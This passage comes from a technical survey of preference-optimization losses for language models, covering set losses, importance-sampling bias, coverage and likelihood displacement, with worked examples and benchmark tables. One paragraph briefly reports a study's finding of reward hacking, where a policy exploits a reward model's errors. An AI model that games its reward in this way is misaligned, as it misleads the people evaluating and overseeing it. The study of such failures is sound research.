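Pairing the methods makes this comparison more informative than one between complete algorithms with different targets. By the equality above, reverse-KL LPO and its paired policy gradient have the same gradient on a fresh batch, so the difference between them must arise on later steps, after the policy has moved away from the sampling policy. Forward-KL LPO already differs from its paired policy gradient on the first step. It beat the reverse version on pass@$k$ in 13 of the 15 cases, which is consistent with its stronger tendency to raise the probability of good responses that the policy rarely produces. Both versions generally kept the policy's outputs more varied than the policy gradients did and had smaller,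 steadier gradients. The win count does not measure the size of the gains, and the 15 cases are not independent tests because they share models and data.

### Moving the anchor every round

EXO keeps one reference policy throughout, while TPO and LPO replace theirs with the latest policy $\pi_t$ in every round, which changes where training ends. An exact update multiplies $\pi_t$ by $\exp(r/\tau)$ and renormalises, so $t$ rounds give the reward-tilted distribution with $\beta=\tau/t$. Each round multiplies the odds of a better response over a worse one by $\exp(\Delta r/\tau)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap, and Qu and colleagues conclude that the average reward converges to its maximum. In the first section's example, the starting policy gives two responses probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With $\tau=1$, the better response's probability rises to 0.40 after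 one round, 0.65 after two, 0.97 after five and 0.9998 after ten, whereas with a fixed reference policy it would stay at 0.40.

The temperature of a single round therefore controls the speed of training, and the number of rounds determines how far the policy moves from its starting point. If $\tau$ changes between rounds, as it does under GRPO's scaling, the total exponent is the sum of each round's $r/\tau$.

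One can re-anchor and still aim for a fixed reward-tilted distribution by putting the penalty into the reward. Replacing $r$ with $r-\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ turns the exact update into

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t^{\,1-\beta/\tau}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/\tau}\;\exp(r/\tau).$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ for $\pi_t$ returns $\pi^*$, so the reward-tilted distribution is a fixed point. Each round multiplies the differences between the policy's log-odds and those of $\pi^*$ by $1-\beta/\tau$, which shrinks them by 10% when $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=1$. (This calculation is not in either paper.) TPO and LPO omit the penalty because they are mostly used with rewards that a program can check, where the aim is to maximise the reward.

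Exact re-anchoring would not make the policy settle on one correct answer, because responses with equal rewards still keep their original odds.

### How sampling noise reduces variety

In practice, each update uses a few sampled responses, and the errors in these updates build up when each round starts from the result of the last. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect through entropy, the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ under the policy, which is high when the policy's responses are varied.

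Training can lower a policy's entropy even when every response gets the same reward. In each round of such training, the policy samples responses from itself and trains to make them more likely, as if each had a reward of 1. The average gradient is zero, so the expected parameters after a step equal the current ones, but the samples still move the parameters at random. If the entropy, as a function of the parameters, is concave along every step the update could take, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected entropy cannot rise, and it falls if the update has any variance. With two responses at probability 0.5 each, a random move to 0.6 and 0.4 in either direction lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673 nats.

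The theorem describes the average change in entropy, so a single step can still raise it. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, but it may not be concave in the parameters, as the theorem requires. For two responses with their log odds as the parameter, this condition holds only while both probabilities lie between about 0.18 and 0.82. Outside that range, small zero-mean steps raise the expected entropy slightly. (The two-response calculation is not in the paper.) The theorem therefore does not prove that every long training run loses variety.

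The experiments support the mechanism in language models. When Huang and colleagues gave every response a reward of −1, so that training made frequent responses less likely, entropy still fell. If the only cause were frequent responses reinforcing themselves, entropy should have risen. In reinforcement learning, entropy fell less with methods that subtract a baseline, at a similar final reward, as expected if noise is part of the cause.

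The weights of a set loss add up to zero, so the gradient is zero if all responses in a fresh on-policy set have equal rewards. This removes the simplest form of this noise. Some noise remains when rewards differ, because correct responses in the set gain probability while equally good ones that the policy did not sample gain none directly. EXO's target does not move with the policy, so these errors do not carry over into the next target.

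Total entropy can fall without correct answers becoming less varied. Huang and colleagues find that wrong answers usually have several times the entropy of correct ones, so a rise in accuracy alone lowers the total. Their remedy, conditional KL regularisation, penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. For each correct response, it takes the log-ratio to the reference policy and subtracts the average log-ratio of the correct responses in the group. The penalty is zero when all these log-ratios are equal. EXO's loss imposes the same condition on responses with equal rewards.

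Experiments tested this conditional penalty by using GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH for up to 20 passes through the data. At strength 1, it preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty of strength 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy.

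## How many responses are needed and where they must come from

The set loss replaces sums over all possible texts with sums over $K$ sampled responses. Statisticians call this step *self-normalised importance sampling*. It estimates an average under a distribution that one cannot sample from and whose probabilities one knows only up to a constant factor. For the reward-tilted distribution, one draws $K$ responses from the reference policy, weights each by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides the weights by their total. For any quantity $f$,

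$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[f(y)]\approx\sum_{i=1}^K w_i\,f(y_i),\qquad w=\mathrm{softmax}(r/\beta).$$

Dividing by the total weight removes $Z(x)$ but biases the estimate. The weighted sum and the total weight are each correct on average, but the average of their ratio differs from the ratio of their averages. This bias can be severe in small sets of responses, and it shrinks roughly as $1/K$ in large ones.

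### A good response that most sets miss

Suppose the reference policy gives one response a probability of 0.01, and its reward is 5 above that of every other response. At $\beta=1$ its weight is $e^5\approx148$ times the others', so its share of the target is

$$\frac{0.01\times148}{0.01\times148+0.99}\approx0.60.$$

But 96% of sets of four don't contain this response ($0.99^4\approx0.96$), and it takes about 230 draws to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Its weight in $w$ is zero when a set of four doesn't contain it and 98% when the set contains it once. The table shows how far the average falls short of 60%.

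| Set size $K$ | Sets that miss the response | Its average weight under $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 92% | 7.4% |
| 32 | 72% | 23% |
| 230 | 10% | 53% |

The usual check on such weights is the *effective sample size*, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which equals $K$ if all weights are equal and 1 if a single response has all the weight. A set of four responses that contains the rare response once has an effective sample size of 1.04. A set of four that misses it has equal weights and an effective sample size of 4, so the value can be high even when the best response is missing.

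For large $K$, the effective share of the draws approaches $1/C$, where

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

In the example $C\approx36$, so 1,000 draws from the reference policy are worth about 28 draws from the target itself.

### If the policy can represent the target

The bias in $w$ does not move the optimum of a set loss, because $P_\theta$ contains the same errors when the policy equals $\pi^*$. In *BRAIN*, Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) prove that $\pi^*$ is the only optimum for the forward KL with any number of responses. The sampling policy need not be the reference policy, but it must be able to produce every response that the policy being trained can produce, and the policy being trained must be able to produce every response that the target can.

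Weighted fine-tuning, which leaves out $P_\theta$, lacks this protection. Its best policy gives each response a probability equal to that response's average weight, which is 3.9% for the rare response with sets of four. Its target is therefore correct only when $K$ is large.

Small sets still weaken the gradient. For the same example, with the policy still equal to the reference policy, the gradient formulas give the average weight with which one set raises the log-probability of the rare response. For the forward KL, this weight is 0.029 at $K=4$ and 0.22 at $K=32$, compared with 0.59 for the full divergence over all texts. For the reverse KL, the corresponding weights are 0.037, 0.048 and 0.050. The forward KL therefore favours neglected good responses strongly only when the sets contain them, and at $K=4$ its weight is smaller than that of the reverse KL. Eight sets of four give a total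 forward-KL weight of 0.23, about the same as one set of 32, so the total number of draws matters more here than how they are grouped.

### If the policy cannot represent the target

When the policy can only approximate $\pi^*$, the set size and the sampling policy affect which approximation minimises the loss. Suppose the rare response in the example still has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 5. The other responses all have a reward of 0 and consist of look-alikes, with a total probability of 0.09, and everything else, with 0.90. The policy cannot distinguish the rare response from the look-alikes, so it has to multiply the probabilities of both by the same factor.

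The table gives the total probability of the rare response and its look-alikes under the best such policy. In the last column, the sampling policy draws the rare response and the look-alikes with probability 0.05 each, and both set distributions use the correct formulas for that sampling policy.

| Loss | All texts | $K=2$, reference samples | $K=2$, other sampling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 64% | 12% | 52% |
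| Reverse KL | 15% | 15% | 90% |

When pairs are sampled from the reference policy, the forward KL averages the targets of the informative pairs. Nine out of ten of these pairs contain a look-alike and have a 50:50 target. In the remaining tenth, the rare response gets 99%. A softmax can't give it more than 100%, even though it outweighs the others by a factor of 148 in the full target. The reverse KL averages the rewards instead, and in this example its optimum with reference samples is the same for every $K$.

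Changing the sampling policy moves the optima of both losses. In very large sets of responses, the importance weights would cancel this shift and return both optima to the values in the first column, but the weights cannot cancel it in pairs. EXO's theorem applies only in the limit of very large sets.

### What the samples have to satisfy

The usual derivation assumes independent draws from a known sampling policy. But when $P_\theta$ is built from $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $w=\mathrm{softmax}(r/\beta)$, $\pi^*$ has zero loss on any set of responses, no matter who wrote or selected them. The loss still needs independent draws to approximate the full KL, so independence determines which approximation training favors when the policy cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly.

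Common ways of building data break this assumption. In one experiment in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) generate six responses per prompt at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A judge model picks the best, and the rejected response is a random draw from the rest. Each temperature is a different sampling policy, and the selection makes the two responses dependent on each other.

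One needs to know the sampling policy $\mu$ only if the loss corrects for it. If one divides $\pi_\theta$ by $\mu$ but leaves the target at $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\beta)$, training produces a policy proportional to $\mu\exp(r/\beta)$. If the responses come from a hosted model that does not reveal its log-probabilities, one cannot correct for $\mu$ but can still use the version with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

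The responses in a set also need to differ. If one answer has a probability of 0.9, 66% of sets of four contain only that answer. Both set distributions are uniform on such a set, so the gradient is zero. Short answers and low generation temperatures make this common. Replacing duplicates with new draws doesn't change which policy has zero loss, but the frequencies in the set no longer reflect the sampling policy's probabilities.

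Stored preference data usually come from other models. The Nectar dataset, which Chen and colleagues use, has seven ranked responses per prompt from different language models. These can be more varied than seven draws from one model, but the reference policy may give all seven a tiny probability. The loss then controls the relative probabilities of responses the policy would hardly ever write, and it constrains the policy's typical responses only through shared parameters.

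It is hard to show that this does harm. Pandey and colleagues compared ordinary DPO on human-labelled pairs with DPO on the fine-tuned model's own responses, labelled by a reward model. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the share of outputs that beat the dataset's preferred response rose from 54.6% to 87.4% according to that reward model, but stayed at 67% according to an independent judge, Mixtral-8x7B. They take this as a sign of reward hacking, where the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Both the responses and the labels changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

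Coverage is the only requirement that remains even when the policy is perfectly flexible, because the loss does not constrain responses that are never sampled. A language model gives every text some probability, but decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens set many of these probabilities to zero.

### Coverage with fixed and fresh samples

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse how much coverage DPO needs compared with RLHF on fresh samples. They define *global coverage* as a bound on the probability ratio that holds for every policy, prompt and response:

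$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

They prove that if no such bound exists, a policy can fit the DPO data almost perfectly and still have an RLHF objective of minus infinity. Their proof uses three responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the policy's implicit reward, up to a constant. If this implicit reward is 0.1 too low for the first two responses at $\beta=1$, each has only 90.5% of its correct probability, and the third response gets the remaining 9.5%. The KL penalty is then infinite because the reference policy never produces the third response.

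This is a worst case. If the reference policy gave the third response a probability of $10^{-10}$ instead of zero, that response would add about 2 to the penalty. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that gradient descent would find it.

If global coverage holds, the gap between DPO's policy and the optimum is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses from the reference policy. A policy that always gives the same response $y$ has a probability ratio to the reference policy of $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ at that response, so for long texts $C_{\text{glo}}$ is extremely large unless one restricts which policies are considered.

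RLHF on fresh samples needs only *local coverage*, a bound on the same ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The KL penalty keeps the trained policy inside this region. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. The bound on the gap then has the same form, with the smaller local constant in place of $C_{\text{glo}}$.

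The local constant can still be huge. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the region extends to a KL divergence of 20. It includes a policy that always gives a response whose probability under the reference policy is $e^{-20}$, so the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that response is about 500 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially with the KL, so they have to assume the constant is reasonably small.

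A set loss with a reward model has bounded scores, like RLHF, but with fixed samples it applies the KL penalty only on those samples, as DPO does. The proofs cover DPO and its squared-loss variant, IPO. Song and colleagues conjecture that other losses on fixed comparisons fail in the same way.

Their remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a reverse-KL penalty towards the reference policy, estimated from fresh, unlabelled responses. On TL;DR summaries with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence to the reference policy from 69 to 49. With Pythia-1.4B, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4% and the KL fell from 45 to 27. These results, averaged over three runs, support the claim that a penalty on stored samples alone lets the policy drift. HyPO's win rate is still below PPO's.

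### A penalty that follows coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak. The reward model's scores are least reliable for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. For a policy $\pi$, the appropriate measure of this risk is the coverage coefficient

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+2\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

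where the *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$ under the reference policy. For $\pi=\pi^*$ this is the $C$ that determines the effective sample size. (That link is simple algebra and does not come from the paper.) A target with poor coverage is both expensive to estimate from samples and risky if the scores are wrong.

Their method, χPO, adds $\beta\chi^2$ to the usual KL penalty. The optimal policy then satisfies

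$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\text{constant},\qquad\phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

where $\phi$ replaces the logarithm in the formula for $\pi^*$. In code, this means replacing the log-ratios in DPO's loss with $\phi$ of the ratios and clipping their difference. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the ratio to the reference policy can reach the order of $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ under the KL penalty, but only about $1+R_{\max}/\beta$ under the combined one.

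In the rare-response example, the combined penalty lowers the target probability from 60% to 4.4% and the coverage coefficient from 36 to 1.12, which raises the share of effective draws from 2.8% to about 89%. The policy loses most of the available gain if the reward of 5 is accurate, but avoids most of the damage if that reward is an error on a response that was very rare in the reward model's training data.

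Huang and colleagues construct an example where this caution leads to a higher true average reward. For ten training pairs, the reference policy gives a safe response a probability of 0.5, two rare responses 0.05 each, and a useless one 0.4. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one of the rare ones has 1, and the rest have 0. The training data may contain neither rare response, and the fitted reward model may then score the wrong one highest. At $\beta=0.2$, the KL-based target for this wrong reward gives the bad rare response 53%, and the true average reward falls to 0.22, below the reference policy's 0.30. The χPO policy gives the bad response 15% and earns 0.36. These percentages and averages follow from the paper's formulas. A set loss that matched the KL-based target perfectly would lead to the same drop in reward.

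Their main theorem shows that, with a suitable $\beta$, the trained policy's true average reward is below that of any other policy $\pi$ by at most order $\sqrt{C^{\pi}/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training pairs. The only coverage in this bound is that of the comparison policy $\pi$, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coverage among all candidate policies. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy. Its bound also contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is about 22,000 for a reward range of 5. The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage and true reward of the comparison policy, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

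### Larger sets and the baseline in BRAIn

BRAIn, the method of Pandey and colleagues, is the forward set loss with $\beta=1$ and importance weights for a sampling policy that they update from time to time. They call the $P_\theta$ term in the loss's gradient a *baseline*.

Removing the baseline turns BRAIn into weighted fine-tuning. This lowered the win rate, as measured by the reward model, from 95.4% to 58.3% on dialogue and from 95.2% to 61.1% on summaries. Pandey and colleagues attribute the drop to slow convergence when the responses don't compete with each other. The finite-$K$ bias would also lower the optimum, but with 32 responses per prompt its effect is probably smaller.

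They also moved from DPO to BRAIn in steps on the dialogue data, with 32 responses per prompt throughout:

| Method | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on 16 pairs, hard labels | 87.4% | 66.8% |
| 16 pairs, softmax of rewards as target | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| One set of 32 | 93.3% | 73.9% |
| One set of 32, refreshed sampling policy | 95.4% | 74.4% |

Moving from pairs to one large set helped most according to both judges, even though it used the same number of responses. Refreshing the sampling policy added 2 points according to the reward model but only 0.5 according to Mixtral, which is well within the margin of error of about 1.2. In a separate test with 2 to 32 responses, BRAIn's win rate stopped improving at 8. A win rate mostly measures typical quality, so this does not show that 8 responses are enough to find rare good ones.

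### Choosing harder negatives

Chen and colleagues use a forward loss with a hard label on one preferred response, $y_0$, and treat the rejected responses as samples for estimating a normalising constant. (Other methods learn an estimate of $Z(x)$ instead.) The gradient of that constant's logarithm is an average over responses that are likely under the current policy, so random rejected responses estimate it poorly. *Contrastive divergence*, an older technique for models with unknown normalising constants, starts from a data point and takes a few random steps towards responses that are likely under the model. Chen and colleagues' method, MC-PO, takes one such step by drawing the rejected response from a set containing the preferred response and the stored candidates, with probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta s)$. It therefore tends to pick *hard negatives*, rejected responses whose probability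 the policy has raised.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Nectar and measured win rates against GPT-4 on two sets of instructions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

| Negatives per prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, random | 33.7% | 33.7% | 34.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, MC-PO | 35.8% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Arena-Hard, random | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard, MC-PO | 63.8% | 64.5% | 66.2% |

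More negatives helped only when MC-PO was used to select them, which took about 30% more training time than DPO. The gain over DPO on Arena-Hard shrank to 0.8 points when all the candidates came from the model being trained. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the candidates' lack of variety.

MC-PO uses the policy's shares twice, first to choose a negative and then to weight it in the loss. This selection has a side effect that the paper does not discuss. In the idealised case where the preferred responses come from $\pi^*$ and many candidates are drawn from the reference policy, the loss settles where $\beta s$ is half the correct $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so hard negatives act like a higher temperature.

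Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient estimate for the normalising constant is unbiased if $y_0$ is drawn from the model's distribution. This motivates a version of MC-PO that regenerates the data three times during training, although it does not meet the proof's condition exactly because it picks the best of several fresh responses as $y_0$. This version raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 66.9% to 72.6%, but DPO with regenerated data and random negatives also reached 72.6%, so fresh data seem to explain the gain. On Arena-Hard, this version of MC-PO scored 77.7% and DPO with regenerated data scored 73.3%, so the choice of negatives mattered there.

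### Refreshing the samples

Fresh samples from the current policy help with the rare response in the worked example only after training has sampled it and raised its probability. At a probability of 1%, 4% of sets of four responses contain it. At 10%, 34% of fresh sets contain it, while the figure for sets from the frozen reference policy stays at 4%.

In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw $K$ responses from the current policy $\pi_t$ at every step. Their method, DAR, has one KL penalty towards the reference policy, with coefficient $\beta$, and another towards $\pi_t$, with coefficient $\kappa$. It then fine-tunes on the responses with the weights

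$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\tau}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\tau}\right),\qquad\tau=\beta+\kappa,$$

where $A$ is the advantage. An exact update with these weights is the re-anchored update with a reference penalty from the previous section, so $\pi^*$ remains its fixed point. The first factor offsets the fact that the samples now come from $\pi_t$. In practice, DAR also normalises the advantages and caps the weights, which keeps a few responses from dominating but makes the fixed point only approximate.

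GPT-4-Turbo compared the outputs of each method with reference responses on three tasks:

| Method | Samples | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | stored | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| DPO | fresh | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO | fresh | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several | fresh | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| DAR | fresh | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

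Fresh samples improved DPO by 6 to 11 points, but on the helpfulness task they also lengthened its replies from 275 to 654 characters, and judge models often favour longer answers. PPO also uses fresh samples, yet it scored below DPO with stored samples on two of the three tasks, so fresh samples alone do not ensure a good result. On TL;DR, DAR did no better than fine-tuning on the best response, which suggests that its exact weights mattered little there.

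## What the loss leaves undetermined: probability outside the sampled set

Suppose a policy's probability for every response in a sampled set falls by a factor of 1,000. Each log-ratio $s_i$ falls by $\log 1000\approx6.9$, and the softmax cancels this common shift, so $P_\theta$ stays the same. So do the loss and its gradient weights, for either direction of the KL. The removed probability goes to responses that nobody scored.

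### A free constant for each prompt

For example, a reference policy might give three sampled responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 and spread the other 0.5 over texts outside the set. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, zero loss requires the policy to divide the set's total probability in the proportions 0.697, 0.256 and 0.047, but the total can be anything up to 1. If all other texts have a reward of 0, $\pi^*$ gives the set a total of 0.81. A policy that gives the set a total of 0.00081 in the same proportions also has zero loss, even if the rest of its output is gibberish.

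*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this *likelihood underdetermination*. The pairwise losses DPO and IPO have the same property because they depend on the policy only through the difference between two log-ratios (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025, *Explicit Preference Optimization*).

As shown earlier, zero loss on every possible set fixes the constant $c(x)$ in $s_i=r_i/\beta+c(x)$, so $c(x)$ is undetermined because the data is finite. With one set per prompt, $c(x)$ can rise only until the set's total probability reaches one, but it can fall without limit. A single long response has so little probability that losing that probability hardly matters. But the policy shares parameters across responses, so a change that lowers the probabilities of the sampled responses usually lowers those of similar texts as well.

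Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that a quite different objective leads to the same DPO loss. They apply the KL penalty in the RLHF objective only to responses in the dataset. If some unseen response scores at least as well as every sampled one, the optimum for the sampled responses is

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\text{out}}}{\beta}-1\Big),$$

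where $r_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward outside the dataset. The ratios between sampled responses match those of $\pi^*$, so a set loss is zero here too. Yet every sampled response ends at no more than $1/e\approx37\%$ of its reference probability, and the best unseen responses take the remainder. The result shows that the loss permits this policy, but not that training would find it.

### InfoNCA: which response came from the target?

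*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024, not the MC-PO group) derives the forward set loss from a guessing task. It starts from *noise-contrastive estimation*, an older technique that fits a model by training it to tell data from noise.

Someone draws one response from $\pi^*$ and $K-1$ from the reference policy, and puts the response from $\pi^*$ at a random position $\nu$. The task is to guess $\nu$. If $\nu=k$, the probability of the whole set is

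$$\pi^*(y_k\mid x)\prod_{i\ne k}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)=\frac{\pi^*(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)}\prod_{i=1}^K\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x).$$

The product on the right is the same for every $k$, and so is the prior probability $1/K$. Both cancel in Bayes' rule, and what remains is the normalised ratio that equals $w_k$, as shown earlier:

$$\Pr(\nu=k\mid y_1,\dots,y_K)=\frac{\pi^*(y_k\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)}{\sum_j\pi^*(y_j\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)}=w_k.$$

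Putting $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the policy's guess, which is $P_{\theta,k}$. Maximum likelihood would then need sets that contain a draw from $\pi^*$, which nobody can sample. Importance sampling replaces them with sets drawn entirely from the reference policy, and gives each response the weight $\exp(r_k/\beta)/(K\,Z(x))$. Estimating $Z(x)$ by the set's own average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ turns this weight into $w_k$, and the loss becomes

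$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\log P_{\theta,k}.$$

This is the cross-entropy against $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\beta)$, which has the same gradient as the forward KL and includes DPO as a special case. The derivation also explains the free constant, because adding the same number to every candidate's log-ratio does not help identify which candidate came from $\pi^*$.

### NCA: judging each response separately

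NCA, from the same paper, uses a task with only one response. It comes from $\pi^*$ or the reference policy with equal probability, and the task is to say which. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from $\pi^*$ is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big).$$

The policy's version of this probability is $\sigma(s)$. The same importance sampling and the same estimate of $Z(x)$ give

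$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^K\Big[w_i\log\sigma(s_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-s_i)\Big].$$

The first term raises log-ratios, mostly those of high-reward responses, and the second lowers all of them. The loss has no softmax over the log-ratios, so adding the same constant to all of them changes its value. In the earlier example with three responses and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 1.39 when all log-ratios are zero and 6.91 after the policy's probabilities for all three responses fall by a factor of 1,000.

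The gradient weight of response $k$ is $P_{\theta,k}-w_k$ for InfoNCA and $\sigma(s_k)(w_k+\frac1K)-w_k$ for NCA. A negative weight raises the response's probability, as before.

| Log-ratio of all three responses | InfoNCA weights | NCA weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.332, 0.089, 0.243) | (−0.166, 0.044, 0.122) |
| −6.9 | (−0.332, 0.089, 0.243) | (−0.664, −0.244, −0.090) |
| 2 | (−0.332, 0.089, 0.243) | (0.214, 0.264, 0.283) |

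At the start of training, NCA's step has the same direction as InfoNCA's and half the size. NCA raises the probabilities of all three responses if they have all become much less likely, and lowers them if they have all become much more likely.

This control over absolute probability comes with a bias when the sets are small. Chen and colleagues prove that NCA's optimum is $\pi^*$, but the proof uses the exact $Z(x)$. When $Z(x)$ is estimated from $K$ samples, the optimal policy gives each response its average weight under $w$, as weighted fine-tuning does. This result is not in the paper, but it follows from minimising the loss for each response separately. NCA with sets of four would therefore give the rare response in the previous section a probability of 3.9% instead of 60%. InfoNCA avoids this bias because its free constant absorbs the error in $Z(x)$.

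### How the two losses perform

Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Various language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 scored them from 0 to 10. GPT-4 also judged the two benchmarks in the table, and people compared each method's answers with DPO's.

| Method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
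|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.2% | – |
| DPO, best against one random other | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA, $K=4$ | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA, $K=4$ | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Going from two responses to four raised the MT-Bench score from 7.38 to 7.63 for InfoNCA and from 7.32 to 7.52 for NCA. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra reward information, but their default reward temperature is 0.01. At that temperature, a response that scores half a point below the best gets a weight of about $e^{-50}$, so $w$ is practically a hard label. The additional responses then help as extra negatives, and their exact scores hardly matter.

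A second experiment used UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, where InfoNCA is identical to DPO. The table gives the average score on eight mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

During training, the likelihood of the preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. Chen and colleagues suspect that this explains NCA's higher scores, since the preferred response to a reasoning problem is often the correct solution. But they used $\beta=0.1$ for both methods without tuning it, and almost all of NCA's lead on the 7B model comes from three sets of school-level word problems.

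Later comparisons with more tuning are less favourable to NCA. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) searched at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates per method. After tuning, every alternative to DPO, including NCA, did about as well as DPO or worse. The most important factor was whether a loss compares two responses or, like NCA, evaluates each one separately. Guo and colleagues also tuned $\beta$ for each method and got mixed results on UltraFeedback. DPO led NCA on AlpacaEval 2 (18.4% to 17.2%), while NCA led on MT-Bench (6.03 to 5.52) and IFEval (26.4 to 19.2), which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

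### Why preferred responses become less likely

The free constant allows the preferred response to lose probability, but something else has to push it down. If every response had its own parameter, a small DPO step would always make the preferred response more likely. In a language model the two responses share parameters. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred response. To first order, a DPO step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

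$$\text{preferred: }\ \|g_+\|^2-g_+\!\cdot g_-,\qquad\text{dispreferred: }\ g_+\!\cdot g_--\|g_-\|^2.$$

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the expression for the dispreferred response. The preferred response becomes less likely if $g_+\cdot g_->\|g_+\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and $g_-$ to be longer. With $g_+=(1,0)$ and $g_-=(2,1)$, the change is −1 for the preferred response and −3 for the dispreferred one. Both become less likely, but the gap between them grows, so the loss falls.

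In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They saw both kinds when they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings such as "yes" gained. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

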